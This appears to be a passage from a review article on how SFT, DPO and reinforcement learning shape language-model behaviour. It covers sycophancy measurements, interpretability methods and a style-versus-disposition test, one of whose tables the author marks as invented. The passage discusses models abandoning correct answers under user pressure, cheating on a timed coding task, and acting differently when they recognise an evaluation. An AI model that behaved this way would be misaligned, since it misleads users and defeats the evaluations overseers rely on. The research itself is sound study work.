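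$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{110+14-(110-14)^2/400}}{400}\approx 0.025$$

and the interval narrows to about 19 to 29 points.

Repeating questions in different wordings gives a less precise estimate than asking the same number of distinct questions. If the 400 items are 40 questions in ten wordings each, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of $1+9\times0.3=3.7$. The independent-samples interval then widens to about 12 to 36 points. Adding wordings makes a battery more representative, but a large gain in precision requires new questions.

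The controls may change the result more than any of this. Suppose that when the user makes no claim, the model gives the same false answer on 15% of items before DPO and 35% afterwards. The user's claim then adds 7 points before DPO and 11 afterwards. Only 4 points of the 24-point increase come from greater deference to the user, and the rest comes from the model giving more false answers even without the claim. None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs.

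### Sycophancy after each training stage

An early test in 2023 found that OpenAI's base models were not sycophantic, which suggested that post-training causes sycophancy. Most researchers suspected preference optimisation in particular, because human raters often prefer replies that agree with the user, and models trained on their ratings often score such replies higher.

Blank and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 fit this suspicion. The table shows how often each checkpoint abandoned a correct answer when challenged. The main measure used challenges that offered no alternative, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The researchers also tried six that named a wrong option.

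| Correct answers abandoned | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, wrong option named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

On the main measure, Olmo 3's sycophancy rate more than doubled after DPO, while Tülu 3's fell. Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to the models that generated the preference pairs. They didn't test any base models, so we can't tell from their results how sycophantic the models were before SFT.

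Yang and colleagues included base models and added SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Its preference stage uses APO, a method related to DPO. Hugging Face produced the final version by merging two checkpoints rather than by running an RL stage. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, correct answers abandoned | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
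| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT, average of four measures | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
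| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model and at least 85% as high as the final model. The preference stage raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of a model's sycophancy comes from pretraining and SFT. They also note that SFT uses between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

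Their percentages depend on where the scale starts. On the opinion questions, a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time, so 50% is neutral. Olmo 3's SFT score is 85% of its final score ($79.6/93.5$), but 68% when both scores are measured from 50% ($29.6/43.5$). Olmo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came in the RL stage. That stage also rewards chat replies that a judge model scores highly, so the increase may not come from rewarding correct answers.

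The SycEval averages combine opposite changes in maths and medicine. After SFT, Olmo 3 abandoned correct maths answers less often (46.9%, down from 76.8%) but correct medical answers slightly more often (86.7%, up from 84.1%). Tülu 3's rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6% in maths and rose from 61.2% to 79.6% in medicine. SmolLM3 showed the same pattern. This may be because SFT on worked solutions helps a model check a user's wrong number but not a made-up medical citation. If so, part of the fall in maths reflects better arithmetic rather than more independence from the user.

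DPO then moved each of Olmo 3's rates in the opposite direction, raising the maths rate to 53.5% and lowering the medicine rate to 82.2%. The pooled increase of 3.3 points combines these two changes.

ELEPHANT's measures can also move in opposite directions. When Olmo 3 replied to forum posters who had been in the wrong, DPO raised the share of replies that validated them from 74.0% to 87.6%. But the share that accepted the poster's framing of events fell from 87.7% to 70.5%, close to the 64.6% for human replies. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference, which supports the advice in *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) to report a profile of separate tendencies.

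### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' measurements agree fairly well. Every challenge in SycEval names the answer the user wants, as in "The answer should be" followed by a wrong answer, so the comparable rows in Blank and colleagues' table are those where the challenge names a wrong option. In those rows, DPO changed Olmo 3's rate by less than one point, compared with 3.3 points in SycEval. Both studies also found that Tülu 3 abandoned fewer correct answers after DPO.

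The doubling in Olmo 3 appeared only when the user objected without offering an alternative, and none of Yang and colleagues' tests use that kind of pressure. When the user suggested a wrong answer, there was also almost no room for an increase, because the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time.

The studies' broader claims do conflict. Yang and colleagues measure the SFT model's score as a share of the final model's, and that share was at least 85% in all nine of their comparisons. On Blank and colleagues' main measure for Olmo 3, it was only 38% ($12.5/33.0$). Yang and colleagues' claim that preference training plays a secondary role therefore holds for the tests they ran but not for sycophancy in general. Blank and colleagues' evidence that sycophancy emerges in DPO comes from one kind of challenge and one training recipe, and Tülu 3's official DPO stage had the opposite effect.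 Which stage is responsible depends on the form of sycophancy and on how the developer made the preference data.

Differences in method may explain some of the remaining gap in absolute rates. Blank and colleagues used easy questions and allowed only a letter as the second answer, while Yang and colleagues let the models write up to 756 tokens and had a judge model grade the answers. Neither study can fully separate SFT from preference training because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the SFT data was written by leading assistant models that had already been through preference training.

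### Gemini with supervised fine-tuning only

Evidence on the training stages of commercial models is rare, but in June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an experiment on two of the company's own models. The team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data alone. It then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

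The battery covered several kinds of conduct:

- In single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, an auditing tool, a judge model counted wrong decisions and signs that the model knew it was in an evaluation.
- Harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful, measured unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals.
- In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit, and a judge model counted attempts to cheat.
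- The team also ran judge models on replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The SFT-only and production models gave very similar results across these tests. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined. It had not expected this, and now plans to intervene at the SFT stage. It does not extend the claim to other model families and says future Gemini versions may differ. It also warns that many of the problems flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

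The comparison doesn't include a pretrained-only model, so it can't show how much each of the two earlier stages contributed. Similar rates can also hide differences on individual items, as happened when Olmo 3's maths and medical scores changed in opposite directions. If earlier finished Gemini models wrote some of the SFT replies, the effects of their reinforcement learning may have reached the new models through that data. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a behaviour in a finished model comes from reinforcement learning.

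Any such battery should record signs of evaluation awareness, because a model may behave differently when it identifies a prompt as a likely test. Suppose a model mentions that it may be being tested in 5% of replies after SFT and 40% after reinforcement learning, while its rate of wrong decisions halves. The later model may have better judgement, or it may only be more careful when it identifies a likely test. Writing each dilemma in two versions, one that reads like a test and one that reads like ordinary work, would help distinguish these explanations. The count of replies that mention a test gives only a lower bound on evaluation awareness, since a model can pick up on the signs of a test without writing about them.

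### Unintended habits from the SFT data

A battery can only test for tendencies that someone has thought of. *Chunky Post-Training* describes a way to search for the rest. A language model writes prompts, a judge scores the replies for a type of failure, and the search then focuses on features of the prompts that produced the worst replies. The researchers then looked for the causes in Tülu 3's public SFT data.

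One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to correct users' mistakes. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject questions of this form even when the premise was true. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. In new SFT runs, removing these examples or adding questions with true premises reduced the error, which confirmed the cause. This habit is almost the reverse of sycophancy, and a battery that contained only false claims by users would score it as a success.

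The researchers measured such habits with matched prompts that differ only in the suspected trigger. In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the solutions called a Python algebra library that Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to other maths questions, without changing their content, raised the final model's use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the model made up the library's output. The habit survived reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers. DPO and RLVR change the strength of such habits unpredictably, so although testing the SFT checkpoint can reveal a habit, measuring its final strength requires testing the final model.

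The prompt can also hide a habit. Tülu 3 rejected true inventions less often when example conversations came before the question, even when those conversations demonstrated the error. Giving an assistant model the same worked examples as its base model may therefore suppress the behaviour under study, so it is worth also running the assistant without them.

### Responses to repeated words

Items can also influence one another when they share a context, and this affects base and assistant models differently. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied repetition priming, the effect in which people process a word more easily when they meet it again. They had 15 models from five families classify 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. The measure was the change in the model's preference for the right answer:

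$$M=\log P(\text{correct})-\log P(\text{incorrect}),\qquad \text{priming}=M_{\text{4th}}-M_{\text{1st}}$$

All seven base models improved strongly, by 5.0 to 6.9 units, regardless of the number of words in between. With natural logarithms, an increase of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150. Most of the eight assistant models improved less, and in five the benefit clearly faded as the gap grew. In two of them, Mistral's and the 14B version of Qwen2.5, repetition made the answer worse. A second experiment, in which models had to supply a missing word, gave a similar contrast. People who did the same tasks fell between the two groups of models, since their benefit faded with distance but repetition never made their answers worse.

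Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repetition automatically, while assistant models re-evaluate the repeated word in its context. A simpler explanation for much of the base models' result is that they could copy their previous label, because the context contained the earlier answers. When the researchers replaced those answers with placeholders, only about 15% of the base models' priming remained. With the placeholders in place, seven of the eight assistant models did worse on repeated words, which copying doesn't explain.

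A battery should start a new context for each item, because otherwise a base model may appear more consistent than the assistant trained from it simply by repeating its earlier answers.

### Predicting what people do

Another way to compare a base model with its assistant is to measure how well each predicts people's answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one person saw and chose. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether "seaplane" is an English word. The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores mean better predictions.

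Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Within the Qwen series, the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. The gap was largest in experiments on language processing and reasoning. Describing the participant's age, nationality and other traits in the prompt made almost no difference.

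Overconfidence could produce such a gap without any change in the model's preferred answer. Suppose people choose one option 60% of the time. A base model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while an assistant that predicts 95% for the same option has a loss of 1.23. Both pick the more popular option, so they are equally accurate. Binz and colleagues checked for this and found that post-training also changed accuracy in ways overconfidence alone can't explain.

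Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people's moves far better than assistants did in repeated games, but worse in one-shot games and choices between lotteries. Assistants won 4.1 comparisons for every one that base models won in one-shot games, and 2.2 for every one in lottery choices. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had any history together. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pulls predictions towards what people ought to do, which makes them more accurate when people behave roughly as textbooks prescribe and less accurate when people retaliate or hold grudges.

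This seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found a disadvantage for post-trained models in every type of experiment. The measures may partly explain the difference. For the one-shot games and lotteries, Shapira and colleagues correlated predictions with the share of people who made each choice, and a correlation doesn't penalise predictions for being too extreme. Binz and colleagues scored predictions of individual responses with a measure that does.

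Post-training can also make a model more human-like if that is its purpose. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier data of the same kind, predicted people better than its base model even on new tasks, with an average $d$ of 0.28. The loss in ordinary assistants therefore comes from what developers train them to do. Good prediction on one set of experiments doesn't make a model a reliable substitute for people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning, the answers of models, including Centaur, differed clearly from people's.

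## Measuring the change inside the network

Token probabilities, written replies and test scores are all outputs, and the same output can have different causes inside the network. If an assistant model answers a question worse than its base model did, post-training may have removed the information the answer needs, or it may have kept the information but changed the readout, the way the network turns that information into an answer.

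A network processes a prompt in several dozen layers. For each token position, every layer computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called the internal state at that position. The state at one position can depend on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, and the network predicts the next token from the last position's state after the final layer. Since a base model and the assistant made from it have the same layer structure, researchers can compare their states layer by layer and position by position.

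### Probes, steering and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from an internal state $h$:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, the state contains the information in an easily accessible form. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with truth in the examples, such as topic. Testing on topics absent from the training examples reduces the second risk.

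Steering changes the states while the model runs, by adding a multiple of some direction $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

If this makes the replies more formal, the direction can influence formality. But a large $\alpha$ can push the states outside the range that ordinary text produces, and almost any large push changes the output in some way. A fair test therefore also includes steering along random directions of the same length.

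Activation patching copies states from one run into another. To compare two checkpoints, researchers give both the same prompt and replace one model's states at chosen positions and one layer with the other's. If $m$ is the measure of interest, the share of the difference that the patch transfers is

$$s=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose a base model scores 0.4 on a test and the SFT model scores 0. If replacing the base model's states at the question with the SFT model's states at one layer lowers the base model's score to 0.1, those states account for $(0.1-0.4)/(0-0.4)=75\%$ of the difference. The difference may have arisen in earlier layers and at other positions in the text, because the states at the question already contain information that the layers below moved there.

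Two models' internal states can look very similar overall even when the features within them have changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four narrow tasks, and the cosine similarity between the states before and after stayed at 0.96 or higher. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split each state into interpretable features. In a late layer, the similarity of the features fell as low as 0.557. The starting model was already an assistant, so these figures don't describe the change from base model to assistant, but the same problem can arise there.

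### The Assistant Axis

In January 2026, *The Assistant Axis* looked for the assistant's persona among directions that represent other characters. The researchers listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system messages for each. Three assistant models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every message, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer states over all the tokens in the rest. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model played the role fully in some replies but still called itself an AI in others.

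Principal component analysis finds the direction along which such vectors vary most, then the next. In all three models, the first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default replies, given without a role, were almost at the consultants' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, they were 0.03 from the end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other leading components. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the average default state minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. This direction is close to the first component but doesn't depend on which component comes first.

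The axis accounts for only part of the variation in the network's states across ordinary chat replies. All the components together account for 19% to 34% of it, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

To test whether the axis exists before post-training, the researchers had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the assistant model's replies and repeated the analysis. The leading component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the assistant model's. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it reads them, regardless of which one it would write by default. Anthropic's summary reports this similarity for multiple base models, but the paper made the comparison only for Gemma.

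The researchers also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axis taken from their assistant versions. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, the researchers had each model complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times per opening at each steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, both models more often described supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and much less often a spiritual or religious purpose. They also listed more agreeable traits, such as friendly and helpful. Gemma also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama became less curious and creative.

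The paper concludes that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters already in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects among characters the model can already write. However, the evidence concerns self-description. The openings test which characters a base model associates with the axis, not whether steering makes it answer a user, keep to one role or stop at the end of its turn. Steering a base model can also reveal only what it already associates with the axis, so it would miss any part of the Assistant that has no counterpart in the base model.

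A model's position on the axis can also be measured during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the three assistant models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted the position of the next reply well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but not how far the position had moved since the previous reply (0.10). Models should therefore be compared on this measure using the same user messages.

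### What a model represents and what it answers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested representation and readout separately in six matched pairs of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families. In the first task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The chat messages written by students had never been published, so the models can't have memorised them.

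Each text's score is the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Now take every possible pair of one AI text and one human text. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the AI text has the higher score, and sensitivity is

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With five texts of each kind there are 25 pairs. If 19 are in the right order, the AUC is 0.76, $z$ is 0.71 and $d'$ is 1.0. If only 10 are, the AUC is 0.40 and $d'$ is −0.36, which means that the human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores. A general preference for the answer "human" has no effect, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged.

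Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model. Two-thirds of the way through the network, their median $d'$ was 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so separating the texts took no special insight into authorship. The models' own answers reflected little of this information. Many were near chance and some were clearly below it. For example, Qwen3's answers after post-training had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper segments.

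When both models in a pair received the same plain prompt, post-training lowered $d'$ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model pairs was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Near chance, a fall of that size means about ten fewer pairs of texts in a hundred are in the right order. Adding two more wordings of the prompt changed the average to −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings, so the result holds on average but not for every model and type of text. The result also describes graded preferences more than decisions, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts.

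Giving the models 16 labelled examples improved most of the judgments for both base and post-trained models, so part of the problem is which features a model takes as signs of AI writing. On the chat messages, most post-trained models took long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than the students'. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing. Even with the examples, the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five pairs of results that could be compared.

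Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. For an ideal judge, moving from the lower figure to the higher raises the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\ln 16\approx 2.77$$

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. But their shifts also varied much more from text to text, as if the stated share were a hint about the expected answer.

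### Negated statements

The second main task produced the opposite result. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements, each containing a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false counterpart. With this many pairs, the highest measurable $d'$ is 4.54, and probes reached it in all six base models. The table compares the models' own answers on this task with their answers on the textbook summaries.

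| Sensitivity $d'$ of answers | Textbook authorship, base | Textbook authorship, final | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 | 0.39 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

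Four base models judged negated statements poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. The other two already judged them well, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse after post-training. The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words in this task, so their figures are less certain. OLMo 3's 0.39 on the textbook summaries is also less certain.

A second probe suggests what went wrong. Laubrock trained it on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe got the negated statements backwards, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. The direction it learned probably tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, $d'$ was positive for the same kind of probe in both models.

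In the stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the main change on both tasks appears at SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and changed little afterward. Other models included exceptions, such as OLMo 3 Instruct, whose judgments of chat messages declined only at DPO.

### Where the change sits

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the lower layers affected the result, which suggests that post-training changes more than the final wording of an answer. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, $d'$ was 0.59, better than the base model's 0.43. With the two models swapped, it was −0.50, worse than the SFT model's −0.04. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline in $d'$. However,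 a stitched model can behave unlike either original model, so these results can't show exactly where the network computes the difference.

Patching adds the position in the prompt. These are the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with states exchanged at layer 16.

| States exchanged | Base model receives SFT states | SFT model receives base states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
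| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| After the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Exchanging the states at the text had almost no effect. Exchanging the states after the text, at the question and the cue for the answer, transferred 96% of the difference in one direction and more than 100% in the other. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2. In the lower layers, however, the text states carried part of the change in Apertus, up to 46% in one direction and 64% in the other, but none in OLMo 2.

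For negated statements, the repair was located in the middle layers in the stitching experiments. In the patching experiments, it was again at the positions after the statement from about halfway through the network, in all four models that Laubrock traced. In earlier layers, the statement's own states also contributed. Patching only those states into the base model transferred up to 82% of the repair in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The OLMo 2 result was similar when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how this model represents a negated statement even before the question appears.

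These results count against calling the change superficial, if that means a change in the last steps or in the format of the answer. Post-training changed early and middle layers and made some judgments much better or worse. But it didn't replace what the models represented. Probes trained on either the base or the post-trained model also worked on the other's states at the text tokens, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$. At the last position, where the answer forms, the loss in the upper layers averaged 0.7 to 1.9. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore fits how these models represent the text better than how they use it, with OLMo 2's negated statements as the clearest exception.

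The training examples may affect whether the readout improves. OLMo 2's SFT data contains 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but Laubrock's search found no requests to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 conversations from the SFT data plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts, with either correct or random labels.

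| Sensitivity $d'$ after fine-tuning | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on the correct labels taught the model to use information it already had, while probes at the text hardly changed. This training made its judgments of chat messages worse, because the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chat messages. A small set of examples can thus set the direction of a readout. But training on the same 20,000 conversations without any authorship judgments didn't reproduce the decline seen in the official SFT model, so the cause of that decline remains unknown.

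### How each stage changes persona effects

Measurements of the output also suggest that SFT reorganises a model more than DPO does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, asked models to answer as a person with certain attributes, then changed one attribute at a time, such as gender or tolerance for risk. The persona effect is the resulting change in the log-odds between two answers. If training merely made a model more or less responsive to personas in general, a single multiplier $g$ would turn every effect $x$ before a stage into the effect $\hat{y}$ after it:

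$$\hat{y}=g\,x$$

Suppose risk tolerance and gender each shift the log-odds by 1.0 before training, and by 2.0 and 0.5 afterwards. The best single multiplier is 1.25, which misses both new values by 0.75. Its total squared error is 1.125, compared with 1.25 for predicting no change, so 90% of the error remains. The table lists the share of error that remains for the real models.

| Error left after scaling | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
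|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |
| OLMo 2 | 63% | 31% |

SFT changed the effects unevenly. In OLMo 3, it strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. DPO came much closer to scaling all the effects by the same factor. A small change is easier to approximate with a single factor, which could explain some of the contrast, but in OLMo 3 the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts. Zhou and colleagues measured only answers, so the result doesn't show whether SFT changed how the model represents personas or how it uses them.

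### Attention heads behind sycophantic agreement

Patching can also identify the parts of the network that pass on a user's opinion. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used science and medicine questions that the assistant version answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. In the run with the opinion, they replaced each head's output at the last position with that head's output from the run without the opinion, and checked how far this restored the right answer.

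Two groups of heads mattered, early ones in the first 17 layers that carried the user's opinion and later ones that retrieved the answer the model went on to give. In a control with no user opinion, the researchers swapped the letters of two options, and only the later heads were involved. Patching four of the early heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

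Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model to see what post-training had changed. For both models, they replaced the user's opinion with a bare assertion, such as "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention for who "I" refers to.

| Comparison of base and assistant | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
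| Correlation of effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, assistant against base | 1.33 | 1.01 |

Both groups of heads therefore exist before post-training, which strengthened the early heads and left the late ones almost unchanged. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the assistant were more than twice as strong there as in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). Picking heads for their strength in the assistant exaggerates this difference, so the slope across all early heads is a safer estimate. Some of the increase may also come from the chat template, which the assistant received while the base model received plain text.

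The assistant relied on partly different heads when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion, compared with eight when the user proposed another answer in a second turn. Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" seemed to suppress the original correct answer. This may help explain why DPO raised Olmo 3's sycophancy only when the challenge named no alternative, but the comparison with the base model didn't include such challenges.

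### Changes at the template tokens

Researchers can use a crosscoder to find changes without first choosing a behaviour to test. It learns one dictionary of features from the internal states of two models, which shows which features both models use and which belong mainly to one. A crosscoder comparison by Minder and colleagues, cited by Laubrock, suggests that much of the effect of chat training appears at the template's special tokens. In a related result, Loos and Eberle exchanged the stored states that later positions read, and found that fine-tuned behaviours moved between models mainly through the positions of the system message and the template.

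This fits the behavioural evidence that an assistant's weights and template often have a larger effect together than separately. The template's markers come between the user's message and the reply, so the network can gather information there about what kind of reply to write. Laubrock's prompts had no template, yet the change still appeared after the text. The important positions may be wherever the prompt sets the task, whether in special tokens or ordinary words. One could test this by running the same patching experiment with and without the template, and swapping the states at the template's markers separately from those at the question.

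## Separating style from disposition

An assistant model that recommends the safer of two investments usually also writes cautiously, using "may" and "consider" and suggesting an adviser. A judge model that rates the reply as cautious may be responding to the recommendation, the wording or both. Training tends to change the two together, since DPO applies one preference label to a whole reply. A test based on tone can therefore indicate a disposition the model doesn't have, or miss one because the tone stayed the same. Internal measurements don't remove the ambiguity, because an internal change measured after the question could affect the answer's wording as well as its recommendation.

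### Rewriting replies into one style

The most direct test holds style constant. A third model rewrites every reply from the base model and the assistant in the same plain style, with instructions to keep each claim, warning, recommendation and refusal. The original judge then scores the rewritten replies, with no label showing which model each came from. Researchers don't appear to have run this test on a matched pair yet, so the figures in this table are invented. In this example, both models answered the same 1,000 requests for advice, each involving a safer and a riskier option.

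| Invented data | Base | Assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged cautious, original replies | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Judged cautious, rewritten replies | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| Recommends the safer option | 45% | 52% | 7 |

Rewriting shrinks the difference from 30 points to 12, so about 60% of the original difference depended on wording. The remaining 12 points have a 95% interval of about 8 to 16, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

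The last row counts only which option each reply recommends, and the models differ by 7 points on it. Much of the rest of the 12-point difference probably comes from content that tends to accompany a cautious tone, such as a warning about losses. A warning isn't style in the narrow sense, because deleting it changes what the user learns. But a model can routinely add warnings and still recommend the same option as before, so the 12 points shouldn't be read as the size of a disposition.

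The rewriting model can also distort the result. It is usually an assistant model, so it may add hedges to a base model's blunt reply, which could be why the base model's score rises from 40% to 44%. To check for this, people can mark the recommendation in a sample of replies before and after rewriting. It also helps to repeat the test with every reply rewritten in the assistant's hedged style. If the difference were 12 points in plain style and 3 in hedged style, the judge's sensitivity to content would depend on the style around it, and a study should report both figures.

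### Comparing statements with choices

A rewritten reply is still only a statement about what someone should do. A stricter test is to have the model make a decision and compare it with the model's description of itself.

*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four assistant models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used DPO to train two versions of each model on the same 12,159 pairs of replies, swapping the chosen and rejected replies between versions. The "Thinking" version favours logic and consistency, and the "Feeling" version favours empathy and personal values. The labels come from the Myers–Briggs personality test, but here they only need to provide a contrast. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the starting models to apply one preference or the other silently and keep exactly to the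 required output format, which left little room for differences in tone.

On a 46-item questionnaire, the prompts appeared to have a much larger effect than the training. In the three models that received both, the Feeling prompt raised the share of Feeling answers to 87–96%, while training raised it to 54–83%. The Thinking prompt lowered the share to 2–9%, while training lowered it only to 30–41%.

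The trained versions nevertheless made very different choices without any prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Response | Thinking version | Feeling version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an indirect answer unclear | 2.7% | 72.4% |
| Asks for more information before recommending a film | 5.9% | 74.8% |
| Accepts a travel proposal | 39.0% | 18.8% |
| Picks the slot machine it has seen less of | 84.2% | 31.3% |

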